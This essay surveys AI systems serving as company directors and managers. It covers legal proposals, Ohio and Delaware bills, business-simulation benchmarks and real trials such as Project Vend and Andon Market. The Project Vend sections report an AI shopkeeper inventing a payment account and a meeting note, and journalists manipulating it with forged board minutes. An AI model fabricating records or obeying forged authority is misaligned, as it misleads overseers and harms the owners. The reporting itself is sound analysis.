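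John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* making a similar argument. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) summarise that argument, writing that several states have no law that plainly stops an AI agent from running a business that no human controls. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, had earlier told the state's AI commission that AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" built into the process, Government Technology reported. The two statements are compatible because in Bayern's method a human starts the company and then leaves.

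Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern's reasoning was largely sound and found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled by a program would be especially suited to crime and terrorism, because prison would not deter the program and it could move its assets between companies or countries faster than the authorities could follow. He also doubted that governments would stop this, because states and countries compete for the fees companies pay to register.

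Part of this danger exists even without memberless companies. Criminals already hide behind anonymous shell companies, and a program can commit fraud without owning an LLC. A registered company at least has assets that a court can seize. Recent evidence better supports LoPucki's point about fees. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, and Spotlight Delaware (2026) quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as calling a new type of company for AI "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

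### Proposals to admit AI systems to boards

In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed that a company be allowed to hire another company to act as its board. They argued that most directors are part-timers with little staff and too little time. A specialist firm could employ experts in audit, pay and acquisitions, and it would have a reputation to protect and assets to pay damages from. Although the proposal was not about AI, it is the reform that requires the least new law. Delaware would have to drop its requirement that directors be natural persons, but it wouldn't have to decide whether software can owe duties.

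A firm hired to provide board services could use AI for nearly all of its work and still be accountable for the result, as an accounting firm is for an audit. This makes appointing the firm a better legal option than appointing the AI system itself. However, if three such firms served most listed companies and used similar models, one error could spread to hundreds of boards at once. A firm would also be tempted to please the executives who could recommend renewing its contract.

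Zhaoyi Li builds on this idea in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), which Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, reviewed in October 2026. Li proposes that AI systems serve as independent directors, in a minority on each board and in a role somewhere between a human fiduciary and a tool. Companies would train them partly on past decisions. She hopes they would reduce conflicts between managers and shareholders and make the quality of boards less uneven. Li accepts that the law would need several changes:

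- Company statutes would no longer require every director to be human, but would set a minimum number of human directors.
- Other rules would cover the AI directors' terms, contract renewals and voting rights.
- Shareholders would gain a right to sue an AI director.

The right to sue is the weak point, because a judgment against software is worth nothing unless the software has money or insurance, or someone else must pay on its behalf. Li's treatment of fiduciary duties leads to the same difficulty. She would protect the duty of care through good training data and careful selection, and the duty of loyalty through impartial coders and varied sources. These precautions are sensible, but people have to take them, so the complaint of a shareholder harmed by a disloyal AI director would be about whoever built or chose it.

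Li answers many likely objections, including bias, opaque reasoning and the risk that human directors will defer to the machine. Heminway was not persuaded to recommend an AI director to the boards she serves on or advises, but she asks how different Li's proposal is from the current practice of directors using public AI tools that nobody has customised for board work. The comparison helps Li, because a designated system that the whole board knows about is easier to test and question than directors' private conversations with chatbots. That is a reason to disclose and standardise AI advice, but a company can do both without giving the AI a vote.

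In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller argued that AI at the time mostly assisted managers, but that later systems might take over management entirely. Much of company law relies on threatening human directors with liability, which would not work if no human were managing the company. The law would therefore have to regulate the company more directly, including the goals people set for it, and company law would become more like public regulation and less a matter of private arrangement.

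This approach addresses the problem more fully than appointing a robot to an otherwise unchanged board, but it makes choosing the goal the main difficulty. A regulator can check that a company has enough capital much more easily than it can check that a goal such as "maximise long-term value while treating suppliers fairly" will lead to acceptable decisions in cases that nobody foresaw.

### Why replacing directors does not remove conflicts of interest

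In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche argued that the hope behind many of these proposals rests on a false comparison between real boards, with all their faults, and technology that works perfectly. They argued that technology does not remove the conflict between managers and shareholders, because someone still has to choose, program and maintain it, and that person's interests can shape what it does.

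Suppose the pump maker's chief executive wants the $50 million purchase because it will raise his pay. He no longer has to persuade a sceptical director. He can choose a vendor whose system tends to favour growth, or instruct the system to weight market share heavily. The vendor also has its own interests, such as selling the pump maker more software.

Defenders of AI directors can reply that a system's instructions, unlike a human director's private motives, are on file. An auditor could change one instruction, rerun the decision and see whether the result changes, but couldn't run that test on a human director who is friends with the chief executive. This reply is persuasive if outsiders can see the instructions and run the test, but the company or its vendor usually controls that access. The argument therefore supports independent control of the system more than it supports making the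 system a director.

### State bills that would bar AI systems from office

Several US states are moving to bar AI systems from serving as directors or officers. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in September 2025, deals most directly with companies. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood, marriage and property ownership. Under its proposed § 1357.04, no AI system could serve as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and any such appointment would be void.

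The ban covers more than boards, because the bill does not define "manager". A company that called its scheduling software a shift manager might break the rule, while one that gave an AI system full control of its prices but no title might not. The bill also requires owners to supervise AI systems whose outputs could affect people's welfare or property, and that requirement would probably have more effect than the ban on titles. Another drafting flaw, which Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office, is that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

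The bill went to the House technology committee in October 2025 and had three hearings by mid-November. The technology trade group TechNet testified against it. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025), shows no vote in either chamber. The bill will probably lapse when the session ends in December 2026. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that Ohio was unlikely to pass any AI regulation by then.

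Missouri's proposed *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains the same ban on AI officers, directors and managers. Versions came before the state House in 2025 and 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in late June, but Missouri's legislature stops passing bills in mid-May, so the bill has probably lapsed.

The laws that states have enacted are about AI personhood. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that these laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and The Regulatory Review also lists bills in South Carolina and Washington. Reports conflict on whether Tennessee's bill has been signed. The Regulatory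 Review called it pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it.

The Regulatory Review criticises such laws for permanently settling the question of AI consciousness while research continues. But consciousness is irrelevant to corporate office. The pump maker is a legal person, though nobody thinks it is conscious. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, but a directorship consists mostly of duties. A better reason to keep AI systems out of office is that nobody has found a way to make them bear those duties.

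### Delaware's proposed trial of AI-run companies

Delaware is heading in the opposite direction. Delaware News (2025) announced in July that the state's AI commission would design a trial of AI agents in corporate governance. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. It would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose manager must be an AI agent working without routine human supervision. The draft would not change § 141(b), so AI systems would still be barred from the boards of ordinary Delaware corporations.

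Under the Delaware draft, the company is the legal person that owns the property and answers in court, and the AI agent only manages it. This is more conventional than the plan described in The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* and in similar language from the draft's sponsors. The draft extends the word "person" to include an AI agent for the purpose of managing the company, which would probably be unnecessary if existing law already counted AI agents as persons.

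These rules would not allow Bayern's memberless company. Each AIC must have exactly one member, either an individual or another Delaware business, and it dissolves if it has none. The operating agreement cannot change this, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. During the trial, only businesses could apply to be members. In theory, an LLC that had lost all its members might apply, but the applicant has to name an individual as its contact with the state.

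Under the draft, the member owes the company loyalty and care even though the AI agent runs it, and no fiduciary duties are mentioned for the agent. If the agent stops working, the member must manage the business and appoint a replacement within 30 days. Because many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, the draft presumes that an AI agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts and knows any fact it can derive from its training. A language model trained on much of the internet would therefore be presumed to know more than any human director does.

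The trial would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking. However, the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals, so an AIC could test its product or service only with other businesses, and an AI-run shop selling to the public would apparently not qualify. A committee under the Secretary of State would choose the participants and could exempt them from particular state rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. Companies would have to keep records of their tests, but the records they gave the state would be exempt from public disclosure. Outsiders would therefore depend heavily on what the committee chose to include in the final report it would have to publish.

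The committee's independence is open to question. The Next Web objects that the official who would run the trial promoted it with the founder of the firm building it. The draft also gives a voting seat to the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, which hears appeals from the court that would decide disputes over AICs' transactions.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue in Fortune (2026) that AI agents are already doing business, and that a legal form would make their conduct traceable and give injured parties a defined party to seek damages from. But if the pump maker runs an AI agent in its own name today, injured parties can already seek damages from the pump maker. With an AIC, they would usually have to seek them from a separate company with limited funds instead. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law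 professor at Berkeley, thought the protection for owners was too generous and poorly justified.

No AIC exists yet. As of 19 November 2026, the draft bill had not been introduced in the legislature, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027, and it would then need a three-fifths vote in each chamber. Several other states recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but Quinn notes that Delaware's plan is unusual in allowing AI agents to serve as managers. No other government appears to have begun an official trial of companies run this way.

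Congress or other states could limit what Delaware allows. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan's safety assessments and the industry's role in it, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. State laws could also conflict. American courts normally let the state where a company is registered decide who may manage it, but a law like Ohio's bill would void an AI manager's appointment in "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". An Ohio supplier that signed a contract with a Delaware AIC might then need a court to decide whether the AIC legally had a manager.

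## How well AI systems run simulated companies

Delaware's draft would let an AI agent manage a company whether or not it manages well. The cheapest way to test its ability is a simulation, in which researchers put an AI system in charge of an imaginary business for a year or more of simulated trading and measure how much money the business has at the end. They can also rerun the same company under a different manager, which is impossible with a real one. Two of the simulations published in 2026 compare language models with a short list of fixed rules, and their results differ on which manages better.

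### How CEO-Bench works

CEO-Bench, which researchers at Princeton University built, puts an AI agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If the balance ever falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, which it uses by writing its own programs. A simulated week goes roughly like this:

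1. The agent reads sales records, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. It can also pay for market research.
2. It sets prices and divides its spending among advertising, product development, customer support and computing capacity. It may negotiate with large business customers.
3. The simulator moves forward seven days. New customers arrive, and costs leave the account daily.
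4. Customers whose monthly bill falls due look at the plans again and renew, switch or cancel.

The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can find only through paid research. A customer buys a plan only if the product seems good enough for the price. Suppose a customer wants a quality score of at least 40 from a $12 plan and at least 60 from a $25 plan, and the plans score 50 and 65 for her. She takes the cheaper one because it exceeds her minimum by more. Then a competitor launches a better product, and her minimums rise by 12 points, to 52 and 72. Neither plan is good enough anymore, so she cancels when her next bill arrives, perhaps three weeks later.

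The agent never sees those minimums and has to infer them from cancellations and complaints, which arrive only after customers are unhappy. Customers' tastes also change, a simulated business cycle affects what they will pay, and competitors copy some of NovaMind's improvements. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy but have diminishing returns. The quality gained from spending *x* dollars a day on one group is proportional to log(1 + *x*/5,000), so doubling the daily budget from $6,000 to $12,000 increases the gain by only about 55%.

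Because costs come before revenue, an agent that invests wisely can look much like one that wastes money. In one early run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had spent more than half of its $1 million by day 30 but finished with $21.3 million.

### Results and their spread

The researchers ran each of 16 models three times and ranked the models by each one's best run. The table gives the newest results for five of them, alongside earlier results that still appear in some accounts.

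| Manager | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Average days survived | Best run in the results The Decoder reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 | 462 | $47.15 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 | 294 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 | 378 | $27.8 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 | 500 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 | 401 | $21.3 million |
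| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | – | – | $15.76 million |

Only Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with, and these three went bankrupt in four of their nine runs. Sol had the most extreme results, with one run ending at $11.31 million and the other two going bankrupt around day 190. Counting bankruptcies as zero, Sol averaged about $3.8 million per run. An investor who owned a hundred such companies might accept that average, but the owner of a single company would be more worried about the two bankruptcies.

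Some models survived by doing little. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max finished all three runs but lost almost two thirds of its starting money even in its best run. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly responded to trouble by cutting spending and waiting. Fable 5, by contrast, kept revising its plan until the final weeks.

The score also leaves out the condition of the company at the end of the simulation. In its best run, Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 had lost all of its customers well before that. Neither lost points for this, because only cash counts and both could plan around a known end date. Fable 5's company still had paying customers in its last week, so a buyer would presumably have paid more for it than the cash it held.

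In the earlier results, three models beat the baseline, a fixed set of simple decision rules with no AI model, but in the newest version none does. The Decoder noted at the time that one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some requests in the other two runs. The baseline earned the same amount in both versions, so the simulated market probably did not change. The difference more likely comes from new runs of the models or from the software they work through.

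That software strongly affects the results. The current version erases the agent's record of its actions at the start of each simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a file of its own notes. Fable 5 and Sol acted less often and earned less when run through Claude Code and Codex, two popular coding assistants. GPT-5.5's best result fell from $21.3 million to about $33,000 between versions. Because results vary this much, three runs are too few to rank models that finish close together, but they are enough to show that none of these models was dependable.

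### Why the fixed rules earned more

A simple set of rules beat every model. Under these rules, the company charges $12, $25 and $55 a month for its three plans and serves one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group, $200 a day on general improvements and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It sets the support budget according to the number of subscribers, adjusts computing capacity once a week, and stops all optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. The spending is high enough that cash would fall to that level in about four months if no customer ever paid.

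The comparison favors the rules in two ways. The researchers tried 24 combinations of prices, targets and budgets over the same 500 simulated days and reported the best one. Each trial used the same random seed as the AI agents' runs, which fixes the simulator's chance events. The rules also used the simulator's own table to pick the best advertising channel for the chosen group, while the AI agents had to work this out from past sales.

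The baseline is therefore poor evidence that a company should replace its AI system with a rulebook. It does show that steady investment in one well-chosen customer group could make far more money than most models did, without any forecasting. The stronger models came closer to this approach. The baseline spent about 97% of its development money on particular customer groups, compared with 88% for Fable 5, 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run.

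Analysis did not limit the best models' performance. Opus 4.8 wrote a program to estimate which customers would leave based on past renewals, and Fable 5 projected its cash for the final weeks under several assumptions about cancellations. Most models could write valid programs and database queries but failed to keep growth, quality and cash in balance for long. Even when the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more money than it started with, although 50 days may be too short for investments to pay off.

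The researchers estimate that an excellent manager could reach about $2.2 billion, but nobody has demonstrated a strategy that does so. They got the figure by roughly halving a total that assumes every customer group signs up and stays. The estimate indicates room for improvement, but not how much a real manager could achieve. Developers have released stronger models since these runs, and one of them may already earn more than the rules.

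### Eight AI executives in one market

NovaMind's competitors are formulas, but *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) made AI executives compete with each other. It placed eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days, each with $500,000 in cash and run by a different language model. Every seven days, the models could change prices, stock orders, marketing, research and capacity. They could see their own records and public prices, but not their rivals' accounts.

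Customers choose among all the products on sale and an outside option, which is to buy none of them. The chance that a customer picks product *i* is

*Pᵢ* = exp(*vᵢ*) / [exp(*v*₀) + Σ exp(*vₖ*)]

where *v* measures how attractive an option is, *v*₀ belongs to the outside option, and the sum covers every product on sale. Suppose there are only two products, and that they and the outside option are equally attractive, so each gets a third of the customers. If one company doubles its exp(*v*) by cutting its price, it gets half of the customers, and its rival and the outside option get a quarter each. Half of the new customers came from the rival, and the other half would have bought nothing. A company can therefore grow at its rivals' expense, by enlarging the market, or both.

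To measure an AI executive's effect on the others, Yan and colleagues ran the market with all eight models, then reran it with fixed rules in charge of one model's company. The rerun had the same starting conditions and random seed, and the seven other models were free to react. Replacing each model in turn gave nine markets, including the one with no replacement. Running these with three random seeds produced 27 markets and 216 company results. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its value at the start.

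The table gives the results in thousands of dollars. The first two columns cover all 24 results for each manager. The last three, averaged over the three seeds, compare markets with all eight models to markets where the rules replaced the named model.

| Manager | Mean score | Bankruptcies (of 24) | Own gain over the rules | Effect on seven rivals | Effect on all eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
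| GPT-6 Astra | 116.94 | 0 | 116.36 | 350.33 | 466.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.44 | 0 | 131.55 | −221.22 | −89.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.04 | 0 | 23.28 | 133.64 | 156.92 |
| Fixed rules | −47.30 | 0 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.50 | 1 | 13.62 | −97.82 | −84.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.79 | 0 | −53.09 | 108.87 | 55.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.33 | 3 | −54.96 | −518.29 | −573.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.36 | 3 | −327.00 | −131.05 | −458.05 |
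| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.88 | 9 | −460.22 | −179.67 | −639.88 |

Three models beat the rules in CEO Arena, including Sol, which never went bankrupt in 24 attempts. In CEO-Bench, Sol lost to the rules even in its best run and went bankrupt in the other two. A company that had seen only one of these tests would badly misjudge how risky Sol is.

The fixed rules also performed differently in the two studies. CEO-Bench's rules made a large profit, while those used by Yan and colleagues lost $47,300 on average. Yan and colleagues chose their rules in a separate search over markets with nine companies and then used them in markets with eight, so better rules for eight companies may exist. Beating fixed rules means little unless one knows how good the rules are. Most of the models, though, fell short of even these rules. Of the 216 companies, only 16 went bankrupt, but 145 ended with a negative score.

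### Private gains and losses to rivals

Sol's effect on the market comes from adding its own gain to its rivals' losses. Compared with the fixed rules, its company did $131,550 better, while the seven rivals together did $221,220 worse, or about $31,600 each:

$131,550 − $221,220 = −$89,670

(The table has −89.66 because Yan and colleagues rounded after adding.) For every dollar that Sol's company gained, its rivals lost about $1.68. Astra's company gained slightly less, $116,360, but its rivals gained $350,330. The total gain of about $467,000 reduced the eight companies' combined loss but did not eliminate it.

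A company choosing between the two models based on its own gain over the rules would slightly prefer Sol. Its accounts would not show the $221,220, which is an externality, a cost that a company's decisions impose on others.

The total counts the companies' money but not the effects on their customers, so it doesn't show that Sol harmed society. Customers may have paid less or received better products because of competition from Sol. Sol appears from the records to have competed harder than Astra. It spent more on marketing and capacity and took more orders, and its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting back. Astra kept its stock and capacity low, and its rivals saved more than they lost in revenue. A competition authority might well prefer the market with Sol in it, because customers may not benefit when companies all spend less and keep the customers they have.

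The averages also rest on few runs. Astra's effect on the market was positive with all three random seeds, while Sol's was negative with two and positive with one. Yan and colleagues also examined each model's effect on each rival, and only four of these 56 effects were reasonably stable across repeated runs. The direction of each model's effect on the market as a whole was more robust, staying the same for seven of the eight models when the comparison was with a company that never changed its opening policies instead of with the fixed rules.

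### Suppliers who cheat

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online shops. The agents choose among 6,886 products and bargain with 576 suppliers, both drawn from data on Alibaba's shopping sites. About a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent, so the agents have to deal with dishonesty, as real managers do. Promotions, natural disasters and supply problems change demand during the year. Fixed bargaining rules set every supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only puts them into words. In Vending-Bench, an older test with a simulated vending machine, a language model plays the supplier and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

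Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. Sol earned the most by far, turning ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1,431,425, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Its sales presumably covered its losses to dishonest suppliers. Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet its profits were only average. This fits its behaviour in CEO-Bench, where it protected its cash and missed out on growth.

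A company that picked its purchasing agent by profit alone would choose Sol, and would then need a person or a separate system to check the suppliers. In the simulation, fraud costs the company only money, but a real company that buys counterfeit or unsafe goods can also face product recalls and lawsuits, which could easily cost more than the original order.

The models also learned little from experience. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which a model bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting the price down over time, though a year of past orders should give a buyer some leverage. Limited memory may be part of the reason. When the record of an agent's work gets too long, the software deletes the oldest part, and the agent keeps only what it has saved from it in up to 20 notes. But every model worked under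 the same limits, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did bargain its prices down.

That model's success calls for some caution, because Fan and most of his colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen team makes it. They also rank it first among models anyone can download, at ¥416,252. They have published their code, so a competitor could check the ranking.

### Moving money between divisions

Most decisions in these simulations are small and frequent. A chief executive of a larger company also has to decide which of its businesses should get more money, and their managers usually disagree. For example, the pump maker's finance chief might want to save cash while its head of marketing wants to expand before a rival does.

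*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 13 scenarios. Its benchmark is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the Princeton one. The model receives the company's finances, its past decisions and the conflicting views of its finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs. It then decides which businesses to take money from, which to give it to, and how much to move. A fixed program grades whether the plan weighs all four views, moves an amount that suits the company's condition, takes account of past decisions, and respects limits such as locked capital.

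All five models did best at respecting the limits, scoring between 79 and 93, and worst at choosing how bold to be, scoring between 58 and 70. Common failures were siding with one adviser, defaulting to caution when the situation was unclear, and forgetting earlier decisions. An AI executive with these weaknesses would produce plans that pass every formal check but are too timid or too aggressive, and directors who check only whether the numbers add up would miss the problem.

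The evidence is thin, however. The models were small or old, and each tried each scenario once. Some of the scores are also odd. Nemotron-9B came last overall, but it scored 86 on the scenarios meant to be hardest and 59 on the easy ones. Dai and colleagues report that models which engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively, but the two models that scored highest for weighing advice also scored highest for boldness.

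The standard for boldness is also debatable. It draws partly on research by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that companies that moved more than half of their capital spending between businesses over a decade created more value than those that moved less. Moving the money may have caused the success, but successful companies may also have had more good projects to fund. In that case, teaching an AI executive to be bolder would not help a company without good projects.

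Dai and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2026, including Allen and McDonald's *How well can AI do strategy?*. In their account, the leading models could write coherent business strategies but had trouble adapting to change, responding to competitors and finding a distinctive position for the company. A board could easily mistake a coherent strategy for a good one, especially if it sees only the document. If every company in an industry asked similar models for a strategy, the trouble with finding a distinctive position would matter most of the three, because their plans might all look alike.

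### Comparisons with people

CEO-Bench and CEO Arena compare models with rules and with each other, so they do not show whether a human manager would do better. In an early comparison with people, University of Cambridge researchers ran a business simulation with 344 participants in 2024. GPT-4o, then a leading model, outperformed the best human players on most measures. But the simulation's virtual board dismissed GPT-4o as chief executive sooner than it dismissed the top human players.

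GPT-4o is far behind current models, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but its dismissals still show how a manager can do well on average and fail at critical moments. CEO-Bench shows the same problem in a more severe form, since Sol's best run and its two bankruptcies happened in the same simulated market.

Researchers at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD gave AI boards and human boards the same business case. This exercise is closer to a director's work than running a software company is. But a single case can test only how well a board uses the documents it is given, argues and reaches a decision. Nobody carries out the decision, so graders must judge it by its reasoning, and language models are good at producing reasoning that reads well.

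### What the simulations leave out

The Princeton researchers left compliance, security and fundraising out of CEO-Bench to keep each run affordable. Leaving out fundraising makes the test harsher than reality in one respect, because a real start-up that is short of cash can sell shares or borrow. Some of the simulated bankruptcies might therefore have been survivable. But it also makes the test easier, because no model had to persuade investors who can ask awkward questions.

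Leaving the law out of the simulator makes the test easier, because an agent never has to give up revenue to comply with a regulation. It also means a high score is no evidence that the agent would refuse an illegal but profitable plan.

The simulated companies have no employees either. In CEO-Bench, agents spend money on product development, and a formula alone determines how much quality improves. No engineer resigns, asks for a raise or ignores an instruction. CEO Arena's decisions don't include hiring or firing. Office politics appears only in Dai and colleagues' scenarios, in a mild form. One model works through the four executives' views and the final decision in a single pass, so a finance chief can't withhold bad news or go to the board without the chief executive's knowledge.

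The simulators also determine which actions an agent can take. An agent in CEO-Bench can change the price of a plan, but it cannot invent a different product. The researchers found no reliable way to grade such ideas, so they reduced the product to a quality score. The agent also cannot buy a rival, or close the company and return the money to its owners. For 13 of the 16 models, closing on the first day would have left the owners with more money than any of the model's three runs did.

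## What happened when AI agents ran real businesses

Real customers can do things that a simulator's formulas don't allow, such as talking the manager into a discount. Since 2025, a few companies have let AI agents run small businesses with real money, and most of these businesses have lost money. The agents made poor business decisions (ability), lost track of their own rules (memory) and told people untrue things (honesty). In some cases, it is also doubtful that anyone could have made the business profitable. A stronger model may make better decisions without being able to fix that problem.

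### Project Vend

Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, began Project Vend in 2025. They put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

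Anthropic reported that Claudius found unusual goods quickly and refused orders for harmful ones, but was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking them up. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

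Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It evidently understood the argument, so the reversal was not simply due to a lack of ability. It may have lost track of its decision or given in to the next person who asked. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please.

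On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after writing a note about a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team supposedly explained everything as an April Fool's joke. The false note would worry an auditor more than the promised delivery, because companies rely on such notes to find out later why somebody did something.

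### An AI chief executive above the shopkeeper

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. They also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve Claudius's financial decisions.

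The business improved as weeks with a loss became rare, and it opened machines in New York and London. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes little of this to the chief executive, Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, as intended. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which, unlike discounts, gave up the full price of an item. It rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many.

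The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of a large order of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". A company that adds an AI supervisor to check an AI manager gets a second opinion only if the supervisor is likely to make different mistakes.

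Checklists helped more. Anthropic required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them, which made its quotes higher and slower but realistic. A third agent, which designed custom clothing and other merchandise, also did fairly well, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the models improved during the same months and the customers grew tired of asking for deals.

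Claudius remained easy to fool about who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius then announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to put Cash back in charge.

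Anthropic then installed a machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where it did not control the customers. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. Joanna Stern, who wrote about the experiment for the Journal, said that a colleague forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and that the agents accepted them. The extra layer of management therefore gave customers a second way to manipulate the business, because anyone who could convincingly imitate the board could overrule the chief executive without arguing about prices.

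A newer agent did better at a similar test. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to mislead Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo rejected a letter one editor had forged on the hotel's letterhead, which named senior colleagues. Vendo also refused to buy firearms or marijuana. These results are encouraging, but a short trial with about 25 journalists is a weaker test than keeping a machine in a newsroom for weeks.

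### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco with an AI executive called Luna in charge. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its written work and a faster, cheaper Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite, to speak on the phone. Customers pick up a corded telephone to tell Luna what they are buying.

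Luna chose the shop's name, look, stock, prices and opening hours. It found painters on a review site, instructed them by phone and paid them afterwards. It posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and picked two full-time employees. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the shop's chief executive. A post published in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists decisions from one week that no human approved beforehand, including orders for tinned seafood, art consignment deals and changes to staff schedules.

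People kept the powers with the largest legal consequences. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, according to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026). Moneywise writes that the two employees report to Luna, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. As a result, said the company's launch announcement, quoted by Blooloop, "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone." The announcement added "For now" and predicted that people would eventually be unable to stay involved in this way. Luna has nothing to lose if the shop fails, although the post in its name claims that it "owns" the shop's results. Andon Labs would pay for the failure, and it owes the rent for three years whatever Luna decides.

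Many of Luna's mistakes were ordinary. It forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's second day. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because it had trouble with a website's country menu. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* also reports misprinted mugs, $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art, and 1,000 toilet seat covers that Luna listed as merchandise. Luna often reordered products that were not selling, a more basic failure for a shopkeeper than any single odd purchase.

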